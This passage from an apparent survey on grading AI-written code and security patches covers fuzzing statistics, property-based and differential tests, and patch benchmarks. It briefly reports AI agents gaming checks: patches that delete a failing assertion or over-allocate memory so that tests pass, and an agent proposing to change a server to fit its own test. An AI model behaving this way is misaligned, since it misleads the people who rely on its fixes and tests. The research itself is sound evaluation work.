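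#### The dispute over undiscovered vulnerabilities

Researchers disagree about whether a clean run provides any information about the vulnerabilities that remain. In *STADS* (2018), Böhme cites Hamlet and Taylor, who argued that fuzzing a program without finding a vulnerability, for however long, justifies no confidence that the program has none. The computer scientist John Rushby gave a reason in the early 1990s. Software can behave completely differently on two nearly identical inputs, so testing one provides little information about the other, whereas engineers can test a bridge at a few critical points because its behaviour changes smoothly between them.

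Spring similarly concludes that fuzzing provides little or no evidence about what remains undiscovered, even when a fuzzer has run for 300 hours and found nothing. Ecologists can estimate the number of fish in a lake by taking two catches and counting how many fish appear in both. Spring argues that this method doesn't work for vulnerabilities because it is often unclear whether two crashes have the same cause, and because the two samples would not be independent.

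Böhme replies that the newer statistics don't depend on smoothness. They use the rare behaviours that the fuzzer has triggered to estimate how much it has not triggered. It is easy to write a program that defeats them by including a branch that almost no input reaches, but Böhme argues that typical programs are not like that. To test the estimates, Böhme ran AFL on six open-source programs for a total of 8.2 months. The estimates were reasonably accurate and improved as the runs went on, even though AFL is guided by coverage.

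Spring's first objection is weaker against *f*₁/*n* when the behaviours are paths or blocks, because a tool can tell these apart automatically. The objection about independence still applies to coverage-guided fuzzers, though Böhme's experiment suggests that the resulting error can be tolerable.

Much of the disagreement comes from the two sides estimating different things. Spring asks how many vulnerabilities remain, and Böhme asks how likely the next input is to reveal one. A program could have a thousand vulnerabilities, each so hard to trigger at random that the chance of the next input revealing any of them is close to zero. Böhme's estimate can help a tester decide when to stop a fuzzer, but a low value is not evidence that few vulnerabilities remain.

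### Time, repeated runs and seeds

Fuzzing is partly random, so two runs on the same program can give different results. Most published advice on dealing with this is for researchers comparing fuzzers, but the same sources of error affect a grade. Schloegel and colleagues reviewed 150 fuzzing papers from 2018 to 2023 and recommend the following:

- **Time:** at least 24 hours per run, and longer if the fuzzer is still making progress. In the review, 27% of the papers used less than 23 hours.
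- **Repeated runs:** ideally ten or more, with a statistical test. In at least one experiment, 55% of the papers used fewer than ten, and 63% of the papers reported no test.
- **Seeds:** either uninformative seeds or several different sets, with the same seeds for every fuzzer and any informative ones made public. Half of the papers did not disclose which seeds they used.

Three runs per fuzzer are too few for the Mann–Whitney test, the usual choice in this field. The test uses only the ranks of the results. Six results can be split into two groups of three in 20 ways, and in 2 of these every result from one fuzzer is better than every result from the other. This would happen by chance 10% of the time, so even a very large difference can't reach the usual 5% threshold.

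The recommended times are hard to apply to large amounts of AI-written code. Ten 24-hour runs on each of the 576 programs in the SAFuzz experiment would take almost 16 years of computer time. The equal-time method averaged 35 seconds per program. That may be enough for a short puzzle solution, but Klees and colleagues warn in an earlier set of guidelines against using short runs to predict what a longer one would find.

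Counting crashes can also mislead. Schloegel and colleagues reran an experiment on three programs with MemLock, a fuzzer that looks for excessive memory use. MemLock reported many more "unique" crashes than AFL, but tracing the crashes to their causes showed that MemLock had found three bugs and AFL four.

Unequal seeds can give one fuzzer a large head start. Schloegel and colleagues examined the published files for the fuzzer PolyFuzz and found that, on one task, it had 58 seeds and its competitor had 39. Before any fuzzing, the larger set covered 814 edges and the smaller one 218. PolyFuzz's developers said that every fuzzer had received the same seeds in the original experiment, but they had not kept those seeds, so nobody can check this.

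## Grading with property-based and comparison tests

A property-based test generates many inputs, as a fuzzer does, but its oracle is a rule, called a property, that can cover much more than crashes. *Spec-Driven PBT* (Shukla, Gupta et al., 2026) gives the example "no user can read a record they were not granted access to", which would suit the invoice shop. A tool could check this property on hundreds of combinations of customers and invoices.

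### Generator, property and shrinking

QuickCheck, a tool from 2000 for the programming language Haskell, made the method popular. Hypothesis is the usual tool for Python. The tester writes the property *P* and a generator, which produces random inputs of a suitable kind. For a program *f*, the test approximates the claim

for every valid input *x*, *P*(*x*, *f*(*x*)) is true

by checking a sample of inputs, 100 by default in Hypothesis.

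*PBT-Bench* (Jing, Wang et al., 2026) illustrates this with a sorting function that loses repeated numbers. The generator produces random lists of whole numbers. The property requires the output to be in order and to contain the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times. The second requirement is needed because a sort that drops numbers still returns an ordered list.

The first list that fails may be long and confusing, so the tool shrinks it by trying simpler lists and keeping those that still fail, until it reaches something like [0, 0]. A failing grade is then easy to check, because anyone can rerun the small input and see what went wrong.

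Generated inputs also make it harder for faulty code to pass, whether by accident or on purpose. *Hypothesis-awkward* (2026) notes that nobody can fit code to samples that don't exist until the test runs.

### A permission rule as a property

Shukla and colleagues tested 25 applications that coding agents had built from written specifications. One was a chat service. Its specification lets a member with the "kick" permission remove another member whose highest role is equal to or lower than their own.

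The generator draws a rank for each of two members. The test gives them the matching roles, sends a real request from one to remove the other, and checks that the request succeeds exactly when the target's rank is no higher than the sender's.

An exploit test for this weakness might only check whether a junior member can remove a senior one. The property also covers members of equal rank and every other pair that the generator draws. Because it also specifies when a removal must succeed, it fails an application that refuses every removal, which an exploit test alone would pass. A fuzzer that only detects crashes would miss both problems.

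A crash detector would miss most of the bugs that such tests find. Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, had a model write tests for ten established programs, including PostgreSQL, OpenSSH and the compiler GCC. Of the 180 bugs they reported to the developers, 24 were crashes, uncaught exceptions or hangs, and the other 156 were wrong results. The study covers bugs of all kinds and gives no count of those that affect security.

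### Rules that compare two runs

Some rules against leaking secrets are hyperproperties, so a test has to compare two runs. In *Testing Noninterference, Quickly*, Hriţcu, Lampropoulos and colleagues (2014) turned such a rule into a QuickCheck property while designing a small simulated computer that labels every number as public or secret. Their generator produced pairs of programs that were identical except for their secret numbers. If both programs finished, the two final memories had to look the same to someone who could see only the public numbers and the labels.

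The first design failed on a pair of four-instruction programs. Each stored a public 1 at a secret address, which was 0 in one program and 1 in the other, so the position of the 1 revealed the address. The second design labelled the stored number as secret, but QuickCheck found that an observer could still see which position had become secret. The leak closed only when the machine refused to overwrite public data through a secret address. A test that looked only for a public 1 in a revealing position would have passed the second design.

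Hriţcu and colleagues eventually found small counterexamples for more than 45 bugs. The search time depended heavily on how the generator built its programs and on the exact wording of the property.

Metamorphic tests, which compare runs in this way, can also check access control without a list of who may see what. In *Metamorphic Testing for Web System Security*, a crawler records the URLs that a site shows to user A but not to user B. The test then requests each URL as both users. If B receives the same response as A, the test reports a vulnerability.

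That relation is one of 76 in a general catalogue for web systems. Together, the relations detected 85% of the targeted vulnerabilities in Jenkins and in Joomla, a system for managing website content. At most 0.19% of the generated inputs led to a false alarm. A person reviewing alarms could manage that rate, but 10,000 inputs could still produce 19 false alarms, and a grader that failed a program on any alarm would then fail a secure one. The relation above also treats the links a site shows each user as the policy for what that user may access. If the invoice shop displayed links to everyone's invoices on every customer's page, the test would have nothing to compare.

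### Comparing two implementations

A differential test gives the same input to two programs that should behave alike and reports any disagreement. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) describes how the developers of Cedar, a language for writing authorization rules, use this method. They wrote a simple model of Cedar in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and proved that the model has key security properties. They compare the model with the production Rust code on random inputs, and use property-based tests for the parts of the code that have no counterpart in the model. The proofs and the comparisons both exposed subtle bugs before release.

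A second implementation can catch mistakes that a metamorphic relation misses. *Retromorphic Testing* (Yu and Guo, 2023) shows this with a faulty program for the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its frequencies. The program has the wrong coefficient in its formula. Under a known relation, adding 1 to the first number of the signal must add 1 to every number in the result. The faulty program satisfies this relation because the formula multiplies the first number by 1 whatever the coefficient is. Comparing its output with that of a correct program reveals the bug.

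Graders rarely have a trustworthy implementation to compare with a newly generated application. The benchmark AutoPatchBench can use differential testing because it grades repairs to existing programs. Differential testing also doesn't establish which implementation is wrong when two disagree.

The chat service contained the kick rule twice, once to decide whether to show the kick button and once to carry out the removal. Shukla and colleagues had two agents write tests for the rule. One started from the specification, and the other saw only the code and tested whether the two copies agreed. Both tests failed on members of equal rank, where the button was hidden but the server allowed the removal. The specification permits this removal, so the server was right. The agent that had seen only the code proposed changing the server to match the button, which would have made its test pass but broken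 the rule by making the application too strict. If the server had been the stricter copy, changing it to match the button could have removed a protection.

### Who writes the property

Developers who use property-based testing say that finding good properties is the hardest part. The method was still uncommon in 2023. *Can Large Language Models Write Good Property-Based Tests?* (Vikram, Sunshine and Lemieux, 2023) reports that 222 of 180,000 Python packages listed Hypothesis, a property-based testing library, as a dependency. Much of the recent work therefore uses language models to find properties.

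Vikram and colleagues had three models write property-based tests for 40 Python functions from their documentation. The best results came from GPT-4 when it first listed properties and then wrote a test for each. Of its 733 tests, 400 ran without errors, and 306 (42%) also reported no violation in 1,000 calls. To find out whether the tests checked anything useful, the researchers altered the functions' outputs to break documented properties. GPT-4's usable tests detected a violation for only 20.5% of the 200 properties.

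Those models are now old, and newer ones do much better. PBT-Bench contains 365 bugs planted in 40 Python libraries and designed so that ordinary random inputs would rarely trigger them. Jing and colleagues told models to write property-based tests, and the models found between 42.1% and 83.4% of the bugs. Shukla and colleagues reached 88% with the newer Claude Opus 5. These figures measure recall, so they don't reflect how many wrong properties the models wrote.

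#### Real failures and false alarms

In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) used an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 to test 933 modules from 100 Python packages. The agent read the code and documentation, proposed properties, tested them with Hypothesis, and reconsidered each failure before reporting it. It produced 984 bug reports at an average cost of $5.56 each.

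A model scored the reports, and two of the researchers reviewed 50 drawn from the top-scoring 80%. They judged 56% to be valid bugs and 32% to be valid and worth reporting. The rate for all 984 reports is probably lower, since the sample left out the lowest-scoring 20%. Of the 21 reports with the highest possible score, 18 were valid. One of the bugs was in NumPy, Python's main numerical library, where a function that should never return negative numbers sometimes did.

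Many false alarms came from the agent's wrong guesses about what a developer had intended. The LookupDict class in the web library `requests` is built on Python's dictionary type, so the agent tested whether it behaved like a dictionary. It doesn't, but a maintainer had already explained that it was never supposed to. The reviewers also found intent hard to judge, and their agreement before discussion was modest.

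Naziri and colleagues ran the same agent with Claude Opus 5, then let its finished tests run for longer. They examined 30 of the 627 distinct failures and found that 9 were real (30%, 95% confidence interval 17% to 48%). For tests written from documentation alone, using the method of Vikram and colleagues, 4 of 30 failures were real (13%). The samples are too small to show that one method is better, but most of the failures with both methods were probably false alarms.

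Screening helps a great deal. Before reporting bugs, Naziri and colleagues had a model filter the failures, then reproduced each remaining candidate themselves. Developers had confirmed 109 of the 180 reports and rejected only 3, with the rest awaiting a reply. An automatic grader that fails a program whenever it violates a property doesn't screen failures this way, so the 30% is a better guide to its risks.

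The rate may be higher on new AI-written applications, because they contain more bugs. Shukla and colleagues had a model review the failing tests from both of their agents, and it linked 379 of 397 (95%) to a likely bug. A person checked 25 of the likely bugs and agreed that all were valid. But the agents had already discarded failures they considered false, so the 95% isn't comparable with the 30%.

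#### Properties from the specification or from the code

What an agent reads affects which bugs it finds. In the 25 applications, the two agents found 169 likely bugs. Both found 70 of these, the agent that began with the specification found 56 that the other missed, and the agent that read the code found the remaining 43.

The code-reading agent missed a bug in a service for sharing source code. When two people submitted changes at the same moment, the service accepted both and then lost one. The other agent had a rule to test because the specification says that the history only ever grows. The code-reading agent also tested simultaneous requests, but only for operations whose code was meant to handle them. For the same reason, it would be unlikely to test who owns an invoice in the invoice shop.

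Specifications also have gaps and often leave out security requirements altogether, so Shukla and colleagues expect their method to do worse when the specification is thin. In one events application, the registration form checked whether a username was taken before the program converted some unusual characters in it. A visitor could therefore pass the check with a name that the conversion turned into an existing one, and only the database's own rule against duplicates stopped the registration. No product specification would mention this flaw, and the agent found it by comparing two parts of the code.

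### Too weak and too strong

A property that is too weak, such as the ordering rule for the sorting function, produces false negatives. Weak properties are common in tests written by models. In the study by Vikram and colleagues, even the tests that ran correctly detected only 44% to 80% of the altered functions, depending on the model and prompt.

Sometimes the property is correct but the test avoids the inputs that would expose a bug. Naziri and colleagues describe a PostgreSQL test that skips any query the server rejects. This prevents false alarms from invalid queries, but the test also can't detect a server that rejects valid ones. In a grader, a test like this could pass code that locks out legitimate users. In another case, the agent found and reported a failure in PyTorch, a machine learning library, but its final test no longer generated the inputs that had caused the failure. Anyone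 who kept only that test would not have detected the bug by running it.

A property that is too strong produces false positives. In the study by Vikram and colleagues, one model generated a property requiring NumPy's running-total function to always return an array of the same shape as its input. The documentation guarantees this only in certain cases, so the test fails on correct code. Other wrong properties failed only on rare inputs, such as dates near the start of a year. People reviewed 219 individual checks and found that 46 (21%) were wrong.

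The researchers could spot most of the bad properties automatically because the libraries were mature, so they assumed that a failing test meant a bad property and not a bug. A grader can't assume that about code a model has just written.

Qian, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Metamorphic Fuzz Oracle Enhancement via Large Language Models*, show how the problem grows when models write rules in bulk. They first inspected 1,068 fuzzing harnesses from OSS-Fuzz and found that only 18.9% checked whether the library worked correctly. They then had three models propose metamorphic relations for ten libraries and add them to existing harnesses:

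| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Relations proposed | 3,475 |
| Relations that two researchers accepted | 2,685 (77.3%) |
| Harnesses written | 12,351 |
| Harnesses that compiled | 10,607 |
| Harnesses that also passed a short trial | 6,228 (50.4%) |

Nearly all the harnesses that failed the trial did so because they crashed too often, which usually means that the relation is wrong or the model implemented it badly. This filter suits mature libraries. On new code it could reject correct harnesses, because a harness that tests a correct relation will also crash constantly if the program keeps violating that relation.

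After three hours of fuzzing each, the remaining harnesses had produced 1,528 distinct crashes, compared with two from the original ten. But 1,466 of the new crashes were violations of the added relations, and the researchers did not establish how many were real bugs. The other 62 were memory errors.

They did trace one case in libyaml, a library that reads the text format YAML. Under the relation, adding blank space to the end of a document should not change its contents. Both researchers had accepted this, but in some YAML text blocks, trailing space is part of the content. The harness crashed 141 times, always on the same check, and every crash was a false alarm. The researchers gave ChatGPT the explanation and an example, and it restricted the relation to documents that end with a line break. The harness crashed 162 times in the next run, and false alarms persisted on other kinds of input.

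### Little use in security benchmarks

Property-based tests appear to be rare in security benchmarks for AI-written code. According to Santos de Moura and colleagues, such benchmarks either check the source code for insecure patterns or run it on attack inputs.

The closest published work was designed for other purposes. Shukla and colleagues checked AI-written applications against properties, but they looked for bugs of every kind and did not score the models on the security of their code. PBT-Bench scores models on how well they test human-written libraries. It includes only bugs that a test can expose without files, network connections or clocks, which makes its results repeatable but excludes weaknesses such as path traversal.

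## Grading AI-written security fixes

An AI-written security fix can be checked against more evidence than a new program can. There is usually a PoC that triggers the flaw, and the project has its own tests. Old vulnerabilities also have the developers' fix for comparison. Researchers can therefore run several graders on the same patch, one after another, and count the bad patches that pass each one. A patch can be bad because it leaves the program open to attack, or because it removes the flaw by breaking something the program is supposed to do.

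### From 73 patches to 5

In 2025, Meta released AutoPatchBench, a benchmark of 136 bugs that fuzzers had found in C and C++ projects. Meta ran a trial on 113 of the simpler bugs, each with its cause inside a single function. The models in that study are now old, but few studies have shown so clearly how many patches remained after each check.

The model received the crash report and the source code of the functions listed in it, and had to rewrite one of them. If the new code didn't build, or the PoC still crashed it, the model received the error and tried again. Llama 4 Maverick produced 73 patches that built and stopped the crash. Meta then fuzzed each patched program for ten minutes, and 44 passed. Of those, 12 also passed a differential test against the developers' fixed version. Security experts reviewed all 44 and accepted 5, all of which had passed the differential test.

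| Checks passed | Patches accepted | Wrongly accepted | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builds, and the PoC no longer causes a crash | 73 | 68 | 93% |
| Also survives ten minutes of fuzzing | 44 | 39 | 89% |
| Also passes the differential test | 12 | 7 | 58% |

The experts didn't review the 29 patches that fuzzing rejected, so the figure of 68 assumes that all 29 were bad. Most probably were, because Meta had kept only bugs for which the developers' fixed version survived fuzzing, which means the patch probably caused any new crash. Even if all 29 were good, replaying the PoC would have wrongly accepted 39 of 73 patches (53%).

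On the same assumption, fuzzing caught 29 of the 68 bad patches (43%), and the differential test caught 32 of the 39 that reached it (82%). Meta reports 41.7% precision and 100% recall for the differential test, counting accepted patches as positives. If rejected patches are counted as positives, as with the other graders, precision is 100% and recall is 82%.

That perfect precision is based on only five good patches. A test that wrongly rejected 45% of good patches would still accept all five about 5% of the time.

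### How the differential test works

The differential test runs the model's version and the developers' version on inputs from fuzzing, and uses a debugger to compare their internal states. The model and the developers may have changed different functions, so the test first has to find a place where a comparison makes sense. It traces the calls that led to each changed function and looks for the nearest point they have in common. It then compares the arguments, return values and local variables in the two programs just above that point.

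Meta admits several weaknesses in the test. If the analysis runs out of time on both versions, the test treats them as equivalent. Some values change from run to run, so the test runs each input three times and ignores anything that varies. It also ignores any field with "build" or "time" in its name, which would include a field called "timeout". For some bugs, the PoC never reached the point in the developers' version where the debugger was set to stop, so there was nothing to compare.

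Those problems mostly make the test too lenient. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *PatchBench* that the test can also be too strict, because two programs can behave identically while their internal values differ. Their own benchmark compares the program's state after it finishes processing each input.

### The developers' later tests

Developers who fix a vulnerability often add a test with the fix. The test usually starts from the PoC, but it also specifies what the program should do with that input, whereas replaying the PoC checks only that the program doesn't crash.

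In *Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair*, Yu, Shi and colleagues (2026) used these later tests to check how reliable the usual grading is. Their benchmark, PVBench, has 209 vulnerabilities from 20 C and C++ projects. They ran three repair tools, each with GPT-4.1 and with Claude Sonnet 4, five times on each vulnerability. The usual standard for success is that a patch stops the PoC and passes the project's existing tests. Of the 2,952 patches that met it, 1,250 (42.3%) failed the developers' later tests.

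In one case, PHP's `range()` function, which returns a list of values between two endpoints, checked types incorrectly. PHP represents each type of value by a number, and the function checked whether both endpoints were text by adding their type numbers. A decimal number and a certain other type gave the same total as two pieces of text, so the function tried to read the decimal number as text, and PHP crashed.

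The developers corrected the faulty condition so that inputs mixing numbers and text went to the code for numbers. The AI-written patch left the condition alone and added a later check that raised an error unless both ends were text. Both patches stopped the crash and passed the existing tests. But PHP's documentation allows mixed inputs, and the developers' new test checks that a call with them returns a list of ten numbers. With the AI-written patch, that call raises an error.

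### Secure, but not what the developers wanted

One could object that the PHP patch succeeded as a security fix, because it removed the crash, and a function that rejects an input may be inconvenient but isn't a vulnerability. On this view, the 42.3% mostly measures how far the patches departed from what the developers wanted.

The objection is partly right. Yu, Shi and colleagues sorted the 1,250 failures by cause. In 680 cases (54%), the patch changed the right part of the code but violated the program's specification, as in the PHP example. In 515 (41%), it changed a different function from the one the developers changed, which the researchers took as a sign that it missed the root cause. In the remaining 55 (4%), the patch was poorly coded. The researchers didn't attack the patched programs again, so 42.3% is not the share that were still vulnerable.

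These categories don't separate secure patches from insecure ones either. One patch in the "poor coding" group, for the compiler project LLVM, added a check for integer overflow that depended on behaviour the C++ standard leaves undefined. A compiler is allowed to delete such a check, in which case the patch would do nothing.

Despite the objection, the PHP patch is still unacceptable because it would break existing scripts that pass a mixture of numbers and text. A grader that requires code to work as well as resist attack should reject it.

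*CodeMechanic* (2026) reports 51 patches from its repair tool that stopped the original attack. On manual inspection, 17 were equivalent to the developers' fix, though some had redundant checks. Another 17 prevented the faulty memory access but behaved differently in some way, and the last 17 broke intended functions. The objection best fits the second group, although some of those patches may silently mishandle malformed input.

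PatchBench tests current models on 213 tasks in C and C++ projects, and measures security and behaviour separately. For security, Shen and colleagues collected inputs that trigger the same flaw as the PoC in slightly different ways, and required the patched program to withstand all of them. For behaviour, they used harmless inputs and the project's own tests. They compared each patched program with a reference fix they had checked by hand.

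The best agent was OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol. Its published percentages correspond to these counts:

| Result for Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | Patches |
|---|---|
| Stopped the original PoC | 207 |
| Also withstood the related inputs | 174 |
| Also preserved the program's behaviour | 126 |

Replaying the PoC would therefore have wrongly accepted 81 of 207 patches (39%). Of these, 33 left the program vulnerable to a related input. The other 48 withstood every related input but failed a behaviour check. The objection could apply to these 48, though perhaps not to all of them, because the behaviour checks also look for new memory errors.

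The 39% figure probably overstates the problem for ordinary bugs. Shen and colleagues chose vulnerabilities whose proper fix lies outside the functions listed in the crash report, the cases where a model is most likely to patch the wrong place. Across all 11 agents, replaying the PoC alone inflated the success rate by an average factor of 1.83.

Shen and colleagues' results may also explain why fuzzing caught so few bad patches in AutoPatchBench, which used only ordinary fuzzing. They fuzzed each vulnerable program for ten minutes with an ordinary fuzzer and for another ten with one that stayed close to the PoC's path through the code. The ordinary fuzzer found a median of 4 new inputs that triggered the flaw, and the directed one found 33.

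Yu, Shi and colleagues inspected the 1,702 patches that had passed the developers' later tests and found that 172 (10%) got around a check without fixing the underlying problem. Some removed the assertion that had failed, and others allocated far more memory than the program needed so that a bad access would be harmless. Together with the earlier failures, this means 1,422 of the 2,952 patches (48%) were wrongly accepted.

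### Attacking the patched program

All of these tests were set before the model wrote its patch, but an attacker can study the patch first and look for a way around it. In *P2PATCH*, Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues (2026) built a repair system that does the same.

One AI agent receives a description of a suspected vulnerability and writes a working attack. A second agent patches the program until that attack fails. The first agent then looks for another way to exploit the same vulnerability in the patched program. If it succeeds, the second agent has to block the new attack too, and this continues for up to four rounds. The grading software runs every attack itself instead of relying on the agents' reports, and it gives no credit for an inconclusive run.

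The researchers ran the system on 101 known vulnerabilities, 60 in Java projects and 41 in C or C++. In 41 of the 101 runs, the attacking agent found a new working attack after the patch had blocked the first one. It found 68 such attacks in total. Four runs were still producing new attacks when they reached the four-round limit.

The 41% is an upper bound on how often the second attack was truly different. The software rejects exact repeats, but it can't distinguish an attack on another weakness in the patch from the old attack in a new form. This limitation is less serious for grading, because the patch failed to stop the attack either way.

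The main experiment used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. With three models from other companies, between 31% and 47% of runs produced a new attack, depending on the model. A higher percentage doesn't necessarily mean a better attacker, because the same model also wrote the patches.

#### Held-out attacks

Blocking more attacks during the repair doesn't prove that the final patch is better, since the patching agent has seen all of those attacks. People therefore wrote a separate set of attacks that the agents never saw. The official project fixes block 324 of them. The other 66 still work after the official fixes and cover only 40 of the vulnerabilities.

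The researchers compared P2Patch with the same model patching each program in a single pass, without seeing an attack. They scored each vulnerability by the share of held-out attacks that its patch blocked, counting a missing patch as zero, and averaged the scores.

| Held-out attacks | Single pass | P2Patch |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked by the official fix | 78.1% | 84.7% |
| Not blocked by the official fix | 42.1% | 62.5% |

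Both improvements are statistically significant, though P2Patch cost $2.09 per vulnerability, compared with $0.45 for the single pass. Most of the gain came from the repeated attacks. Giving the model only one working attack produced a smaller improvement that could have been due to chance.

The held-out attacks also exposed flaws in 22 of the 98 patches that P2Patch accepted. Each of the 22 failed to block at least one held-out attack that the official fix blocks, although it had blocked every attack from the repair process and passed both a check for broken behaviour and a review by two people.

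In one case, showing the model an attack made its patch worse. The Java library Hutool had a flaw that let a crafted archive write files outside the intended folder. The single-pass patch blocked four of the five held-out attacks. After seeing a working attack, the model repaired only the path that attack used, and its patch blocked one of the five. The attacking agent then found no way around this patch, so the system accepted it.

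### When the official fix is incomplete

The 66 attacks that survive official fixes are a problem for any grader that treats the developers' fix as the right answer. Iranmanesh and colleagues give an example from plexus-utils, a Java library that many build tools use.

The library can unpack archives, but at first it didn't check where each file would end up, so a crafted file name could place a file outside the chosen folder. In 2016 the developers added a check that each file's full path began with the path of the chosen folder. This stopped the reported attack and versions that went further up the folder tree.

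But the check compared the two paths character by character. If the target folder was "reports", a file could still land in a neighbouring folder called "reports-old", because that name also begins with "reports". The redirect programs that accepted attack-example.com as part of example.com had a similar flaw. A correct check compares whole folder names.

The correction came more than nine years later, in November 2025, and added the separator that marks the end of a folder's name, so "reports-old" no longer matched. The commit record in openSUSE's *File plexus-utils-CVE-2025-67030.patch of Package plexus-utils* (2025) lists GitHub's Copilot agent as the author, with a human co-author. The gap received its own CVE number, and *CVE-2025-67030* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, rates its severity 8.8 out of 10.

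A grader that replayed the 2016 attack would have passed the first fix throughout those nine years. A differential test that compared patches with that fix would also have passed any patch with the same gap. It might have rejected a patch that closed the gap, because the two versions would treat some files differently.

Iranmanesh and colleagues traced 23 gaps that official fixes had left open in 19 projects. Developers later closed 14 of them, after a median of just over two years. The other 9 were still open in August 2026, and the researchers reported them to the projects. Some of the open gaps may not be exploitable.

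AI-written patches sometimes do better than the official ones. *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* (2026) describes two vulnerabilities where the official fix failed to stop even the known attack, but some AI-written patches stopped it and passed the functional tests. For a third vulnerability, in Apache InLong, some models protected a second route to the flaw, which the official fix had missed. A grader that scored patches by their similarity to the official fix could have marked these patches down.

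### What a replayed attack cannot establish

A vulnerability's root cause is the coding mistake that makes an attack possible. Attackers can often reach the same mistake in several ways, and replaying an attack tests only one of them.

A flaw in the programming language mruby (CVE-2022-1276) shows the difference. Shen and colleagues explain that mruby compiles a program and then runs the result. If a function call has 15 or more arguments, the compiler should pack them into a single list. Because of one wrong number in the compiler, it sometimes didn't. The part of mruby that runs the program then treated an ordinary value as a list and read memory it shouldn't have.

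The developers corrected the number. An AI agent instead added a check, at the place where mruby had crashed, that the value was a list. The PoC no longer worked, but other functions that read their arguments the same way were still vulnerable. And if the first argument happened to be a list, the check passed and mruby silently continued with the wrong arguments.

More replays help but may still not distinguish a deep repair from a shallow one. In *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair*, Wang, Basque and colleagues (2026) compared their repair tool, Kumushi, with Codex on 178 C and C++ vulnerabilities. They replayed the PoC and related inputs from a fuzzer, and ran the developers' tests. None of these checks showed a statistically significant difference between the two tools.

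Experts then compared the patches without knowing which tool had written them. On the 144 vulnerabilities where both tools produced a passing patch, the experts preferred Kumushi's patch 68 times and Codex's 39 times, and judged 37 pairs equal. A difference this large would be unlikely if the tools were equally good (p = 0.0065). Wang and colleagues conclude that replayed tests are complete but not sound, so they can accept bad patches.

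Expert judgement has limits too. There is no agreed way to identify a root cause, so the experts were giving an informed opinion. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) cites a study in which five developers judged each of 189 patches, and all five agreed on only 118.

### Accepting a patch

The organisers of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge judged each patch by manual inspection as well as test results. One competing system, described in *ATLANTIS* (2025), submitted patches for 42 vulnerabilities. The patches had passed the system's own tests, but the organisers gave credit for 31 of the 42.

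Functional tests seem to make a large difference. *PatchIsland* (2026), which describes the part of that system that writes the patches, breaks the 42 patches down by type of vulnerability. For vulnerabilities that the organisers had planted, 27 of 28 patches were correct. For unplanned vulnerabilities, only 4 of 14 were correct, although all 14 stopped the attack. The paper suggests that this was because the unplanned vulnerabilities had no functional tests.

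Differential tests, the developers' later tests and PatchBench's reference fixes all require a correct fix to exist already, so they are useful for benchmarks but not for deciding whether to accept the first patch for a new vulnerability. The remaining options are to replay the original attack, try related inputs, run the project's existing tests, attack the patched program again and have someone review the code.

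If those checks find nothing wrong, *Patch correctness in automated program repair* advises treating the patch as unresolved rather than correct. In one older study it reviews, generated tests exposed faults in 39 of 79 suspect patches and left the other 40 undecided. Iranmanesh and colleagues similarly describe their own system's result as "bounded hardening, not proof".

Current research treats blocking the original proof-of-concept exploit as only a minimum requirement, because a patch that does so may still leave the vulnerability open or break the program.

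## Validating a grader and estimating what it misses

A grader can be wrong, just like the programs it checks. Its output doesn't show which of the programs it passed are insecure, so someone has to run it on programs whose security is known from another source and count the grader's mistakes. Each old vulnerability provides two such programs, the versions before and after the developers' fix.

### Six checks on CASE-Bench

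Yu and colleagues built CASE-Bench, which appeared in November 2026, from 1,236 vulnerability records. A first screening left 488, mainly by removing records whose fixes changed more than ten files. The team picked 236 of these to cover a range of weaknesses and projects, and ten security experts tried to turn them into tasks. They dropped cases where the project wouldn't build or the attack no longer worked, and another 21 where the vulnerable code didn't form one coherent region. That left 144 CVEs, one of which supplied two tasks. The code a model must write has a median length of 10 lines and a maximum of 1,207. Memory safety accounts for 65 of the 145 tasks, injection for 42 and access control for 25.

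The team then put the grader through six checks:

| Check | Required result | Outcome | What a failure would reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable version | Works, and the attack succeeds | 145 of 145 | A dead attack, or functional tests that already demand the protection |
| Patched version | Works, and the attack fails | 145 of 145 | An attack test that reports harm whatever the program does |
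| Independently written secure version | Works, and the attack fails | 143 of 145 | Tests that accept only the official fix |
| Version that refuses everything | Fails the functional tests | 145 of 145, after stronger tests for 6 tasks | Credit for code that does nothing |
| Repeated runs | Identical verdicts | 145 of 145, after repairs to 3 start-up scripts | Verdicts that depend on chance |
| Manual audit | Experts reach the same verdict as the grader | 95.7% agreement | Errors on model-written programs |

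The checks on the vulnerable and patched versions are both needed, because an attack script that always reported success would pass the first and one that always reported failure would pass the second.

A test author who has studied the official fix may write tests that reject other good solutions. To guard against this, a reviewer for CASE-Bench wrote a secure version of the missing code before seeing the official fix. This also showed whether the task was possible at all. In 51 tasks, the official fix also changes other files, which stay vulnerable while the model works, so a secure solution has to work by filling in the missing code alone.

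Two of the reviewers' versions failed. Both tasks can still be solved, because the official code for the same region passes every check. In each case, either the reviewer made a mistake or the tests were too narrow, and only the second would be a fault in the grader. The 143 versions that passed show that the tests aren't tied to the official patch, but each task was checked with only one alternative, so the tests may still reject other secure solutions.

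After the first review, 38 of the 145 tasks went back to the experts for a second round, and 9 of those needed a third.

The manual audit is the most direct evidence about the grader's intended use, because it covers programs that models wrote. Experts tried to exploit the programs by hand and compared their verdicts with the grader's. Raw agreement can flatter a grader when most programs are insecure, since it could match the experts most of the time by condemning everything. Yu and colleagues therefore also give Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

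κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The audit's kappa was 0.90.

### Programs that work but have a known flaw

The old vulnerable version is an example of a more general control, a program that works but contains a known flaw. The program has to work because otherwise the functional tests would reject it, and nobody would learn whether the security tests can detect the flaw.

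*Last Secure Code Benchmark* shows why this control is needed. It took most of its vulnerabilities from a collection called CVE-Factory, which came with security tests. Many of those tests examined the text of the source code. Some searched the patched file for a keyword or an error message, and some never loaded the project. One test accepted a vulnerable program after a single comment line was added.

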